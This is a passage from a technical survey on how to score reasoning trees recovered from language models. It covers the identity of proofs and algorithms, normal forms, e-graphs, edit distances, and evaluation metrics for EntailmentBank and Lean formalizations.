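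The subtraction version takes more steps and produces partial results that the division version lacks, yet most mathematicians would call both Euclid's algorithm. People also use the name for a third version, in which each remainder is the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number, above or below. For 8 and 5, the ordinary remainders are 3, 2 and 1, while this version gives 2 and 1.

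The answer also depends on which operations count as a single step. On a simple machine that divides by repeated subtraction, the difference between the first two versions disappears. Reasoning trees have the same problem, since 3 × 4 could be one node or two, one for each addition in 4 + 4 + 4. Nikolaou found that writing out one step of a proof in more detail lowered the proof's similarity to the original from 1 to 0.78, even after he put both proofs into a standard form.

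Blass and colleagues also argue that whether two procedures are the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose one program produces a long text and a second program reads it. We can store the whole text, or save memory by recomputing each character whenever the second program needs it. Someone with plenty of memory may see the difference as an implementation detail, while someone programming a small device may not. Reasoning trees raise a similar choice when steps share a result.

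Even for a fixed purpose, judgements of sameness may not be transitive. Blass sorts his students' exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting one paper at a time, and then merging the stacks. Changing the stack size from four papers to five hardly seems to matter. But the method is pure merging if each stack holds one paper, and pure insertion if all the papers are in one stack. A series of changes that each seem trivial can therefore turn one textbook algorithm into a different one.

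A serious objection to a scorer that accepts any tree within a fixed edit distance of the reference is that this rule does not define an equivalence relation. Suppose the limit is two edits. The left-to-right and right-to-left trees for a four-term sum are each two edits from the balanced tree, but four edits from each other, so the relation is not transitive. We could make it transitive by also accepting any tree connected to the reference by a chain of trees, each within two edits of the next, but the scorer would then accept every tree, including a × b for a + b.

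The objection is weaker against a relation based on laws. Any number of swaps and regroupings leaves the same numbers and operations in the tree, so a long chain of them can't turn a sum into something else. The paper makes a strong case against one relation for all programs and purposes, but a benchmark usually has only a few operations, and its designers can state its purpose. Blass and colleagues themselves expect that "different purposes will yield different notions of sameness".

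### The debate on the identity of proofs

The logicians' debate about when two proofs are the same goes back to a question that David Hilbert considered for his 1900 list of problems but left out. In *The Problem of Proof Identity*, Straßburger dismisses two answers as trivial. One counts proofs as the same only if they are written identically, and the other counts them as the same whenever they prove the same theorem. For reasoning trees, these answers are the strictest and loosest standards of sameness.

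Došen compares two proposals that lie in between. The first, which the logician Dag Prawitz formulated around 1970, counts two proofs as the same if they have the same normal form. Normalization produces this form by removing detours, in which a proof builds up a statement and then immediately takes it apart.

By Prawitz's standard, the two proofs about Erin are the same, although their intermediate conclusions differ. Combining the two rules before applying them to her is a detour, and removing it leaves the annotated proof.

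The logician Solomon Feferman objected to this way of treating general statements, arguing that a proof that establishes something about everyone and then applies it to one case contains more information than a proof about that case alone. Prawitz replied that a proof is the result of applying certain operations, not a collection of sentences. Both positions are reasonable for logic, but Feferman's seems more useful for interpretability. Researchers would want to know whether a model has worked out that cold people are white, because it could then apply this to anyone.

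The second proposal, from Joachim Lambek, compares proofs by how they generalize. From "p and p", we can conclude p by taking either the first p or the second. We then replace the letters with different ones wherever the rules allow. The first proof becomes "p and q, therefore p", and the second becomes "p and q, therefore q". These have different conclusions, so the two proofs count as different. A scorer that tags repeated numbers similarly distinguishes the two 3s in 3 + 4 + 3.

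The two proposals agree only for limited parts of logic. Došen also reports that the relation based on normalization is maximal for several simple logics, which means that if we count even one more pair of proofs as the same, all proofs with the same premises and conclusion become equal.

The two proofs of p from "p and p" show how this can happen. Write $\pi_1$ for taking the first part of an "and" statement and $\pi_2$ for taking the second, and suppose we declare them equal when both parts are the same. Let $f$ and $g$ be any two proofs of B from A. Together, they form a proof $\langle f,g\rangle$ of "B and B". Taking its first part gives back $f$, and taking its second part gives back $g$, so

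$$f=\pi_1\circ\langle f,g\rangle=\pi_2\circ\langle f,g\rangle=g$$

In classical logic, any two proofs with the same premises and conclusion become equal if we start from the standard equations for proofs and make every statement fully interchangeable with its double negation ("it is not the case that not A"), an assumption many people would accept. Straßburger describes several ways to avoid this collapse, but each gives up an equation that logicians would like to keep.

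In arithmetic, adding distributivity to swaps and regrouping increases the class of a × (b+c) from 4 trees to 12, but it doesn't make all correct calculations equal. Scorers can therefore choose more freely which laws to include than they can in logic, though the collapse there is a good reason to check what a new law implies before adding it.

### Attempts at a principled relation

Maximality can also support a particular choice of relation. Suppose everything the relation counts as the same really is the same, and some statement has at least two different proofs. If the relation is maximal, it can't be missing anything, because any addition would count those two proofs as the same. Došen considers this an efficient way to justify the normalization proposal. But the argument applies only where logicians have proved maximality, and it assumes that removing a detour never changes a proof,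 which Feferman disputed.

Straßburger takes a different approach and sets out four requirements for a good relation:

- A computer can decide whether two proofs are the same in polynomial time.
- Proofs that count as the same differ in length by at most a polynomial factor.
- The relation can handle partial proofs.
- The relation doesn't depend on the notation of a particular proof system.

The requirement about length counts against normalization, because removing auxiliary results can turn a proof that fits on a page into one larger than the universe. *Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs* similarly suggests that mathematicians would not equate a short proof using three clever lemmas with an extremely long one without them. For arithmetic, the requirement allows swaps and regrouping but rules out unlimited use of distributivity, because expanding each extra bracket doubles the number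 of products.

Straßburger argues that combinatorial proofs meet all four requirements for classical propositional logic, which covers "and", "or" and "not" but not "everyone" or "someone". A combinatorial proof is a graph that links the statements that justify each other and records which ones the proof copies or discards. It leaves out the order of the steps and the bracketing of repeated "and"s and "or"s. This is a good example of a relation with a clear rationale, but Straßburger leaves its extension to "everyone" and "someone" open, and the rules about Erin need "everyone".

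*Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of a program's steps. By this definition, two programs that return a true-or-false value unchanged can express the same algorithm even if they are written differently.

Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, proposes a distance instead of a yes-or-no relation. To get from program $i$ to program $j$, we apply a chain of transformations $s_1,\dots,s_n$. Each transformation must preserve the function of every program, not just of the one we are changing. The distance is

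$$d(i,j)=\min_{s_1,\dots,s_n}\ \max_{m} K(s_m)$$

where $K(s_m)$ is the length of the shortest description of transformation $s_m$. Only the most complex transformation counts, so a long chain of simple ones doesn't add up to a large distance. Apart from a small constant, "at most $t$ apart" is therefore an equivalence relation for any limit $t$, which isn't true of edit distance.

Researchers can't use this distance as a score, because Doubrovinski proves that no algorithm can approximate it in general. His condition on transformations is still a useful test for proposed laws. For example, replacing + with × preserves the answer to 2 + 2 but not to 3 + 3, so it isn't a law.

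Nikolaou's comparison of proofs that there are infinitely many primes is the best evidence that one relation won't be enough. Euclid's proof takes a supposedly complete list of primes, multiplies them, adds 1 and finds a prime factor of the result. That factor can't be on the list. Nikolaou compared this proof with a rewritten version of it, a proof by Goldbach that uses a different sequence of numbers, and a proof by Furstenberg that uses topology.

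| Similarity to Euclid's proof | Euclid rewritten | Goldbach | Furstenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree edit distance | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Tree edit distance between normal forms | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Results the proofs depend on | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Missing prime the proofs find | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

Plain tree edit distance couldn't distinguish a rewrite from a new argument. Furstenberg's proof is the furthest from Euclid's when proofs are compared by the results they depend on, but the two find the same prime on all 1,024 lists that Nikolaou tested. That agreement disappeared completely when he used a different valid way to extract a number from one of Furstenberg's steps. He recommends reporting several measures side by side instead of a single number. For a study of reasoning trees, it would be simpler to decide first what the score should show.

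### Choosing the laws for a task

The first step is to name the question. A study might ask whether the model used the right premises, produced the right partial results or worked in the right order. Each question calls for a different rule:

| Question | Swaps | Regrouping | Solving order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model combine the right premises with the right operations? | Allow | Allow | Ignore |
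| Did it produce the right partial results? | Allow | Don't allow | Ignore |
| Did it take the steps in the right order? | Allow | Don't allow | Check |

For the last question, the scorer also needs a record of when each step happened. It should accept every order that respects the dependencies, unless the study is about one particular order.

The second step is to declare which laws hold for each operation. The regrouping column matters only if the question allows regrouping and the same operation occurs twice in a row.

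| Operation | Can the operands be swapped? | Can repeated steps be regrouped? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact addition or multiplication | Yes | Yes |
| Addition with rounding, or with a cap when negative numbers occur | Yes | No |
| Subtraction or division | No | No |
| "And", maximum, minimum | Yes | Yes |
| Average of two numbers | Yes | No |
| Joining text, combining if-then rules | No | Yes |

Laws that connect different operations need a separate decision. These include distributivity, rewriting a − b as a + (−b), and replacing x + x with 2 × x. The declaration should also specify the range of numbers, which parts of the problem can vary, what counts as a single step and how to treat a result that several steps use. Researchers should write all this down before recovering any trees, so that the results can't influence the rule.

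Suppose the buyer of the 4 boxes of pens gives 3 pens away, and the reference tree is (4 × (6+5)) − 3. If the question is about partial results, the scorer allows swaps for the addition and the multiplication but not for the subtraction. This gives a class of four equivalent trees, all of which produce 11, 44 and 41. A model that computes 4 × 6 = 24 and 4 × 5 = 20 falls outside this class, and the study should report a different correct procedure, not an error. If the question is only about premises and the scorer also allows distributivity, the class grows to 12 trees and includes that model. A model that computes 3 − 44 fails under both rules.

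## Computing a score over an equivalence class

Once a study has chosen its laws, it needs a way to score a recovered tree against the reference tree's whole class. Comparing it with every member is often impractical, because even a sum of eight terms has over 17 million trees. One alternative is to convert both trees to a normal form, the member that a fixed rule selects to represent each class, and compare the results. Another is to find the smallest distance between a member of one tree's class and a member of the other's. A scorer can also compare only features that all members of a class share, such as their leaves. These methods can all recognize equivalent trees, but they give different distances between trees that are not equivalent.

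### Flattening and sorting

For operations that are both associative and commutative, finding the normal form takes two steps:

1. Flatten: wherever a node has the same operation as its parent, remove it and attach its operands to the parent.
2. Sort: working upwards from the leaves, put each node's operands in a fixed order, such as shortest first and then alphabetical.

Take the expression (c + (b × (d × a))) + ((f − e) + b). Flattening merges the three plus signs into one with four operands, and the two multiplication signs into one with three. Sorting turns the product into a × b × d but leaves f − e alone, because subtraction isn't commutative. It then orders the sum, which gives

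$$b + c + (f-e) + (a\times b\times d)$$

A sum of four different terms has 120 trees and a product of three has 12, so 1,440 trees share this normal form. A model that computes e − f produces a tree with a different normal form.

The scorer has to flatten before it sorts, because sorting first can give equivalent trees different results. For example, (a+b)+c becomes c+(a+b) and flattens to c+a+b, while (a+c)+b becomes b+(a+c) and flattens to b+a+c.

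Gascón, Lohrey and colleagues (*Grammar-Based Compression of Unranked Trees*, 2018) prove that flattening and then sorting gives two trees the same form exactly when the associative and commutative laws can turn one into the other. The proof allows an operation to have either law without the other, so a scorer can flatten a chain of if-then rules without sorting it, or sort the operands of an average without flattening them. If the study is about partial results, the scorer should only sort, because flattening erases the grouping. Flattening also gives full marks to a model that adds all the terms in one step, so a study meant to exclude such models has to check for them beforehand.

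Flattening takes linear time for a fixed set of operations, and sorting takes polynomial time. Both results hold even for compressed trees, which can store a repeated part just once. This helps when steps share results. For example, a graph of 30 steps, each adding the previous result to itself, expands into a tree with over a billion leaves. Gascón and colleagues show that a computer can compare two such graphs without writing out the trees.

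### Why variables make the problem hard

Sorting works because every leaf has a label, which gives every operand a definite place in the order. A variable in a pattern could stand for any tree, so it has no definite place. A scorer needs patterns if it accepts any calculation of a given form, such as x × (y+z), or has to find where a law like distributivity applies. The matching problem is to decide whether replacing the variables with trees can make the pattern equivalent to a given tree.

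Even the pattern x + y matches a + b + c + d in 14 ways, because x can stand for any group of one, two or three terms. With n terms, there are $2^n-2$ ways. Finding one match is easy here, but it becomes hard when the same variable appears in several places in the pattern.

To see why, suppose x + y + z has to match yes + no + no, where "yes" and "no" are leaf labels. Each variable must take one of the three leaves, so exactly one variable is "yes". Now suppose many such sums are joined by minus signs and share variables. A match has to assign "yes" or "no" to every variable so that each sum contains exactly one "yes". This is one-in-three satisfiability, which is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for matching would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

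Kapur and Narendran (1987), in *Matching, Unification and Complexity*, list AC matching as NP-complete, a result that they and Benanav published in 1985. It stays NP-complete even if each variable appears at most twice, but takes only polynomial time if each appears once. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Associative and Commutative Unification* (2013) proves that matching is W[1]-hard in the number of variables, so the exponential part of the running time probably can't depend on that number alone. These results don't affect a scorer that compares a recovered tree with a fixed reference, because neither tree contains variables.

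Variables do matter if a benchmark leaves the names in a formula open. Akutsu, Mori and colleagues (2021), in *Tree Edit Distance with Variables*, define a distance for this case:

$$dist(T_1,T_2)=\min_\theta\, d(T_1\theta,\,T_2\theta)$$

Here $d$ is the ordinary edit distance, and $\theta$ replaces each variable with a label, using different labels for different variables in the same tree. The formulas (x+y) × z and (x+z) × y are then at distance 0, because swapping the names y and z turns one into the other. Both are at a nonzero distance from (x+y) × x, which uses one variable twice.

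For ordered trees, checking whether this distance is 0 takes polynomial time, but computing it is NP-complete. For unordered trees, checking for 0 is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, for which nobody knows a polynomial algorithm. The check takes polynomial time if the number of children per node has a fixed limit. Trees with two operands per step meet this condition, but flattened trees may not, since a flat sum of 50 terms has 50 children.

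This distance suits names that the problem leaves arbitrary, but not numbers that it specifies. A scorer that treated the numbers as variables would count (2+3) × 4 and (2+4) × 3 as the same, though the first equals 20 and the second equals 18.

### Storing the whole class in an e-graph

Some sets of laws have no convenient normal form. With distributivity, for example, a scorer could multiply out every bracket, but this can make the tree enormous. An e-graph avoids choosing one form by storing all the equivalent trees together. *Better Together* (2023) describes it as a set of classes, each containing equivalent nodes. A node's operands are classes, so a single node that adds c to the class containing a + b and b + a represents both (a + b) + c and (b + a) + c.

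Equality saturation fills the e-graph by applying every law wherever it fits, keeping the old trees alongside the new ones, until nothing new appears. Two trees are equivalent under the laws if they end up in the same class.

Rosin, Ullrich and Hack (2026), in *Associativity and Commutativity in Equality Saturation*, work out the exact size of the e-graph for a sum of $n$ different terms. Each non-empty set of terms has its own class, so there are $2^n-1$ classes. A set of $k$ terms can be split into a left and a right part in $2^k-2$ ways, each of which needs a node. Adding these up over all the sets and including the $n$ leaves gives

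$$3^n-2^{n+1}+n+1$$

nodes. For eight terms, that's 255 classes and 6,058 nodes, which is a very compact way to store 17 million trees. For 20 terms, it is about a million classes and 3.5 billion nodes. (Rosin and colleagues describe both counts as growing like $2^n$, but by their own formula the number of nodes grows like $3^n$.)

*SPORES* (2020) describes this problem in a system for optimizing matrix calculations, where reordering and regrouping a long product would soon fill the available memory. To avoid this, the system applies each law in each round to only a limited random sample of the places where it fits. If the full process can finish, the sampled version very probably reaches the same result. But a scorer that stops early can't conclude that two trees are different just because it hasn't yet shown that they're equivalent.

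Sometimes the process never finishes. If the laws include associativity and x × 0 = 0, an e-graph that starts with a × 0 produces (a×a) × 0, then longer and longer products.

Rosin and colleagues propose storing each sum as a flat collection of terms, much like the normal form above. The e-graph for an $n$-term sum then grows only in proportion to $n$, and the example with a × 0 finishes. But this method misses some matches. The pattern x + (−x) should match a + b + (−(a+b)), with x standing for a + b, but the flat sum has no node for a + b. Memory use also remains exponential for some other sets of laws, and the results so far are preliminary. A scorer that allows only swaps and regrouping doesn't need an e-graph, because flattening and sorting are enough.

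### Sorting can exaggerate a small mistake

Normal forms are reliable for a yes-or-no answer. The trouble starts when a scorer measures the distance between two normal forms that don't match.

Suppose the reference is a + b + c and the model uses z in place of a. Before sorting, one relabelling turns a + b + c into z + b + c. Sorting changes the second sum to b + c + z, which raises the ordered edit distance to 2, for deleting a from the front and inserting z at the end. A single edit is not enough, since the trees have the same size and differ in all three positions.

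The error can be larger if the wrong number moves a whole subtree. Changing a to z in (a×d) + (b×c) gives (b×c) + (d×z) after sorting. The repair with the fewest edits relabels all four numbers, so one wrong number counts as 4 edits. Longer products would need more edits. Augsten (2019), in *Similarity Search*, lists sorting followed by an ordered edit distance among the naive methods that fail, because the error can grow in proportion to the size of the tree.

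We can fix this by flattening the trees and then using the unordered edit distance, which needs no sorting. In both examples, the distance is then one edit. To keep b − a from matching a − b, we can add two marker nodes under each minus sign, labelled "first" and "second", and attach the operands below them. Reversing a subtraction then takes two edits.

Flattening has its own, smaller instability. If the reference is (a+b)+(c+d) and the model computes (a+b) × (c+d), flattening turns the reference into a single plus sign with four operands but leaves the two inner plus signs in the model's tree. The distance is 3, although only one operator is wrong. If the model computes (a+b) − (c+d) instead, the two markers under the minus sign raise the distance to 5. For trees with two operands per step, one wrong operator never produces a distance above 5, however large the tree is.

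### The smallest distance can break the triangle inequality

Taking the smallest distance between the two classes avoids both problems. The wrong number is then scored by comparing (a+b)+c with (z+b)+c, and the wrong operator by comparing (a+b)+(c+d) with (a+b) × (c+d). Each pair is one edit apart. Proof Blocks similarly bases partial credit on the distance to the nearest valid solving order.

However, Augsten points out that trying every order of the siblings takes factorial time, and the result can still be far from the true unordered distance.

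The smallest distance between two equivalence classes may also violate the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance from one tree to another never exceed the sum of the distances through a third. Bille notes that the ordinary edit distance satisfies this inequality whenever the edit costs do.

Let A, B, C and D each be a difference of two numbers, such as $A=a_1-a_2$, with all eight numbers different. Consider three trees:

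$$X=(A+B)\times(C+D),\qquad Y=A+B+C+D,\qquad Z=(A+C)\times(B+D)$$

Y stands for any grouping of the sum. Replacing the multiplication sign in X with a plus sign gives (A+B)+(C+D), which is in Y's class, so X and Y are 1 edit apart. The same change turns Z into (A+C)+(B+D), so Y and Z are also 1 edit apart. The triangle inequality would therefore require X and Z to be at most 2 edits apart.

To find the real distance, we can use the rule that a mapping must preserve which nodes lie below which. There are two possibilities:

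- The mapping pairs a plus sign in X with one in Z, say the plus signs of A+B and A+C. The two numbers in B lie below this plus sign only in X, and the two in C only in Z. None of these four numbers can therefore map to itself, so each needs an edit. Every other pairing of plus signs also leaves four such numbers.
- The mapping doesn't pair any plus sign in X with one in Z. It then takes two edits to get rid of the plus signs in X and two more to create those in Z.

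Either way, the distance is at least 4. Four edits are enough, since we can relabel the two numbers in B as those in C and vice versa. X and Z are therefore 4 edits apart, twice what the triangle inequality allows.

It fails because the two short distances use different members of Y's class. The first ends at (A+B)+(C+D), the second starts from (A+C)+(B+D), and neither includes the regrouping that turns one into the other.

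One solution is to make regrouping an explicit free move and allow chains of moves. In *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) define distance as the lowest total cost of any sequence of permitted transformations and edits. If swaps and regroupings are free, the route from X to Z through the sum costs 2, and the triangle inequality holds. In a follow-up, *ASSESS* (2025), they instead look for the largest distance that obeys the triangle inequality, never exceeds the ordinary edit distance and respects a chosen set of transformations. For swaps and regroupings, the two distances are the same.

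However, the chain from X to Z passes through a wrong calculation. It changes a multiplication to an addition so that regrouping is allowed, then changes it back. This places X and Z closer together than their smallest distance suggests, even though no law connects them. The distance is also hard to compute, so *ASSESS* uses an upper bound from a heuristic search.

The paper's general definition has another problem if taken literally. It limits the distance between two expressions to at most the distance between any pair whose equality would imply theirs. Since 1 and 2 are one edit apart, and the false equation 1 = 2 implies every equation, no two trees could be more than one edit apart. The software should avoid this in practice because it searches with a short list of proof steps. Still, the problem is another reason to declare the permitted laws one by one.

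Grouping models by the similarity of their trees relies on the triangle inequality, as does inferring that two models close to the same reference must be close to each other. A study that only compares each recovered tree with one reference does not rely on it.

### Comparing features that all members share

Every tree in an AC class has the same leaves and the same number of each operation, so a score based only on these features can't penalize harmless reordering or regrouping. But it also gives (a×b)+(c×d) and (a×c)+(b×d) the same score, even though confusing them is a serious mistake.

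For a much stricter score, we record the operation at each node of the flattened tree and the set of leaves below it. For subtraction and other operations that don't commute, we also record which leaves belong to the first operand. If all the leaves are different, two trees with two operands per step have the same features only if they are equivalent. The distance is the number of features that appear in just one of the trees, and it obeys the triangle inequality. This is the labelled Robinson–Foulds idea applied to flattened trees, so regrouping a sum adds nothing to the distance.

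The table compares the methods on the examples above, with each edit or unshared feature counting as 1.

| Method | a+b+c and z+b+c | X and Y | X and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatten, sort, ordered edit distance | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Flatten, unordered edit distance | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Smallest distance between classes | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Chains of edits and free regroupings | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Operations and leaf sets of flattened nodes | 2 | 4 | 4 |

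A wrong leaf changes the feature of every node above it, so one mistake deep in a tree can lower the score a lot. Smaller features reduce this effect. For example, we could record only pairs, each made of an operation and one of its immediate operands, so that a wrong number would change just one pair. But these pairs are the same for (a×b)+(c×d) and (a×c)+(b×d), so the wrong grouping would again not lower the score.

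Database researchers have developed features between these extremes. *Approximate Joins for Data Centric XML* compares unordered trees by small subtrees of a fixed shape, called windowed pq-grams. This takes time proportional to $n\log n$ for a tree with $n$ nodes, so it is practical for collections of trees too large for an exact unordered edit distance.

### Which method to use

For an exact check, the scorer should flatten and sort both trees according to the declared laws and report only whether the normal forms match. This is fast and has no tuning parameters. A mismatch is conclusive if the recovered tree is accurate.

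The unordered edit distance between flattened trees is a good default for a graded score. For small trees, Paaßen's search computes it exactly in a reasonable time. For larger trees, the constrained distance is an option because it can be computed in polynomial time, and flattening the trees removes its heavy penalty for regrouping sums. *A Constrained Edit Distance Algorithm Between Semi-ordered Trees* extends the constrained distance to trees that are neither fully ordered nor fully unordered, which may remove the need for markers under minus signs. The smallest distance to the reference class is better for seeing which correct tree the model came closest to, or when a wrong operator should count as exactly one mistake.

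When recovered trees are noisy, it is better to score them by shared features than by an exact match. A probe may miss a step or attach a fact to the wrong branch, and its output may not form a tree. One misread operator changes how the scorer flattens the tree, so an exact check can fail because of the probe rather than the model. The scorer can check for each feature separately, even without a complete tree, then calculate precision and recall and compare them with the results for an untrained copy of the model. If the probe gives probabilities, the scorer can use them directly instead of first choosing a single tree that may be wrong.

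## Scorers that already allow for equivalent structures

People who grade written solutions dealt with equivalent trees long before anyone tried to recover a tree from a model. Their scorers start from an exact expression, proof or formal statement, so probe errors can't distort the result. This makes them a fairly clean test of what a scorer gains by allowing for equivalent structures. Proof Blocks, for example, accepts every valid order of a proof's lines. Other scorers allow for differences ranging from reordered premises to any algebraic identity.

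### Math word problems

Programs for solving math word problems have often translated the text into an equation first. Many equations fit the same problem, so designers must choose which one the program should produce. Roy and Roth (2015), in *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems*, chose what they call a monotonic tree. In such a tree, a subtraction directly connected to an addition is always above it, and no two subtractions are directly connected. Multiplication and division follow the same pattern.

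For example, (a − b) + c has an addition above a subtraction, so it becomes (a + c) − b. Likewise, (a − b) − c becomes a − (b + c). In a calculation with only these two operations, the numbers that increase the total end up on the left of a single minus sign, and those that reduce it end up on the right.

The operation that joins two numbers, found at the lowest node with both numbers below it, then no longer depends on the grouping. It is a plus if the numbers are on the same side of the minus sign and a minus if they are on opposite sides. Roy and Roth could therefore train a classifier to predict the operation for each pair of numbers, then build a tree that fits the predictions.

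This conversion goes beyond swaps and regrouping because it moves numbers across a minus sign. In the first example, it also replaces the partial result a − b with a + c. A scorer could use it to check which numbers a model combined and the sign of each, but not the intermediate values.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Translating a Math Word Problem to an Expression Tree*, used equivalence to clean up training data. They trained neural networks to write the equation for a problem. Each problem came with one recorded equation, so training penalised the network for writing any other, even a correct one. They addressed this with equation normalisation, which removes differences in bracketing and, where the laws of arithmetic allow, puts the numbers in the order they appear in the problem. The networks then solved more problems in Math23K, a collection of about 23,000 Chinese school problems.

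This improvement concerns learning, since Wang and colleagues judged the networks by their numerical answers, but it matters for probes too. If the reference trees group similar problems differently for no good reason, a probe trained on them has to fit arbitrary differences, and its score will drop. Researchers could avoid this by normalising the reference trees before training the probe, unless they want to measure the grouping itself.

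### Proofs in EntailmentBank

EntailmentBank, which Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues introduced in 2021, contains 1,840 school science questions. Each has a tree that derives the answer from a set of facts, with 3.2 steps on average. Its scorer pairs every inner node of a model's tree with the reference node whose leaves overlap most with its own. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of leaves, the overlap is

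$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A step counts as correct if its premises match those of the paired reference step. Reordering premises or independent steps, or renumbering conclusions, doesn't affect the score, but regrouping does.

Gupta (2026), in *From Sentences to Proof Trees*, gives an example about whether human hunting can make sloths extinct. The reference proof first combines two general statements to conclude that hunting can make animals extinct, then applies this to sloths, and then adds the human hunters. The proof could also apply one general statement to sloths first and add the other afterwards. The two proofs that Erin is white differ in the same way, but there ProofWriter's annotated tree starts from the particular case, whereas EntailmentBank's annotators combined the general statements first.

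EntailmentBank's scorer gives the alternative proof about sloths full marks for its leaves, because it uses the right facts. However, only the proof's last step matches the reference, so its step F1 is 33%. The simpler bracket F1 would penalize this regrouping less, giving 67%, because the two trees also share the set of facts below the second step.

The scorer also compares the wording of intermediate conclusions, using a trained similarity measure called BLEURT. A tree counts as correct overall only if all its leaves, steps and intermediate conclusions match. Gupta lists these results for the version of the task in which the model receives only relevant facts:

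| System | All leaves correct | All steps correct | Whole tree correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter | 89.4% | 38.2% | 35.3% |
| MetGen | 100% | 41.9% | 36.5% |
| NLProofS | 90.1% | 42.3% | 38.9% |
| Gupta's fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0% | 42.1% | 37.9% |
| FRVA | 94.0% | 44.4% | 40.3% |

The systems nearly always use the right facts, but most of their trees fail on the steps. Some of these failures are real errors, since Gupta found invented conclusions and misused facts in her model's proofs. She also found plausible proofs with a different structure, and she lists the metrics' sensitivity to structure as a limitation. She doesn't report how common such proofs are, so a system that scores 40% might make mistakes in nearly 60% of its proofs or in far fewer.

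Gupta also tried to train her model to ignore the order of premises, by adding 1,313 training proofs with swapped operands. The number of fully correct trees rose from 116 to 121 out of 340. But when she sorted the training examples from short proofs to long ones, adding the same proofs lowered the number from 119 to 108. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the extra proofs helped.

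A further round of training rewarded the model for resembling the reference tree, including in length. This raised the best result from 127 correct trees to 129. Such rewards also push a model towards the annotators' choice of grouping, so a higher score may partly mean that the model has learned their habits. The same concern applies to any study that fine-tunes a model on reference trees and then looks for those trees inside the model.

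Annotating several proofs per question would reduce the problem. Some questions in ProofWriter and some of the arithmetic problems that Dilgren and Wiegreffe used already come with several solutions.

### Formal statements in Lean

Researchers who train models to translate mathematics into a formal language such as Lean also need to compare trees, because a model may write a correct statement that looks quite different from the reference. These trees represent statements instead of reasoning, but their inner nodes are still operators, and researchers still have to decide which differences a scorer should count.

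GTED is an edit distance that can allow swaps and regroupings without adding to the distance. The version that Liu and colleagues tested had only one extra transformation, which renames variables without tracking which part of a statement each variable belongs to. As they acknowledge, this version therefore still penalised writing y + x instead of x + y.

They compared its verdicts with those of four Lean experts on 205 translated statements from miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and 93 from ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. They measured agreement by accuracy and by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

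$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of statements on which the scorer and the experts agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given their respective rates of yes answers. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

On miniF2F, GTED agreed with the experts on 145 of 205 statements, for a kappa of 0.44. BLEU, which only counts matching runs of words, agreed on 140, for a kappa of 0.37. On ProofNet, each agreed with the experts on 65 of 93, and their kappas were almost identical. The paper doesn't report results for GTED without renaming, so we can't tell whether even this one transformation helped.

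### A search through Lean's library

The follow-up, *ASSESS*, does include such a comparison. Its measure, TransTED, adds transformations to the edit distance through a search:

1. Join the two statements with an equals sign.
2. Use Lean to replace this equation with others that would be enough to prove it. To show that f(x) = f(y), for example, it's enough to show that x = y.
3. After each replacement, compute the ordered edit distance between the two sides, and explore the equations with the smallest distances first.
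4. Stop when Lean proves an equation, when the search has reached its size limit, or after 10 minutes.

If Lean finds a proof, the distance is 0. Otherwise, it is the smallest distance that came up during the search.

TransTED uses a Lean command that searches Lean's library for equations that could rewrite the current one, and it tries the top five suggestions at each step. The permitted laws are therefore whatever the search finds in a large library, rather than a short list declared in advance. A newer version of the library or a longer time limit could change the score.

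The search can correct very misleading distances. One ProofNet exercise asks for a proof that a nonzero rational number times an irrational one is irrational. The model's translation had different variable names, listed two assumptions in the opposite order and wrote r × x where the reference had x × y. Its similarity to the reference was 0.24 by ordinary edit distance and 1 after the search. Another correct translation went from −0.03 to 1. (The negative value comes from dividing by the size of the larger tree.)

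Liu and colleagues tested TransTED on 1,247 pairs of statements, with translations from four models and labels from seven experts. The table shows how often each scorer disagreed with the experts about whether two statements were equivalent. BEq accepts a translation only if a prover can derive each statement from the other.

| Scorer | miniF2F: wrongly accepted | miniF2F: wrongly rejected | ProofNet: wrongly accepted | ProofNet: wrongly rejected |
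|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 45% | 26% | 24% | 56% |
| BEq | 2% | 54% | 1% | 67% |
| Ordinary tree edit distance | 37% | 28% | 59% | 18% |
| TransTED | 27% | 31% | 53% | 18% |

Adding the transformations raised kappa from 0.31 to 0.35 on miniF2F and from 0.23 to 0.30 on ProofNet. TransTED judged 5 more of the 831 pairs correctly on miniF2F and 11 more of the 416 on ProofNet. The search took 51 seconds per pair on miniF2F and 131 on ProofNet, compared with just over a second for the ordinary distance.

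On miniF2F, the scorer that allows more equivalences rejected slightly more correct statements, although we might expect it to reject fewer. It improved by accepting fewer wrong ones. This is possible because Liu and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each scorer. If the search raises the scores of correct statements, the best cut-off can also rise and exclude more of the wrong ones.

They chose each cut-off to maximise kappa on the same pairs they used for the comparison, so all the results for graded scores are somewhat optimistic. The best cut-off for TransTED was 0.61 on miniF2F and 0.38 on ProofNet, which suggests that a cut-off chosen on one set of problems won't suit another.

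TransTED's 70% accuracy on miniF2F is lower than a scorer would get by accepting every pair. The experts judged 614 of the 831 pairs equivalent, so that scorer would be right 74% of the time. But its kappa would be 0, and TransTED's is higher, so TransTED does give some information about which statements are equivalent.

The experts also recorded whether the two statements had a similar structure, before and after transformations that preserve meaning. These labels are closer to what a structural score should measure, but the reported comparison uses only the equivalence labels. It therefore tests whether a structural score can predict that two statements mean the same thing, but not whether the score gives partial credit fairly.

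### When the reference or the judges are the problem

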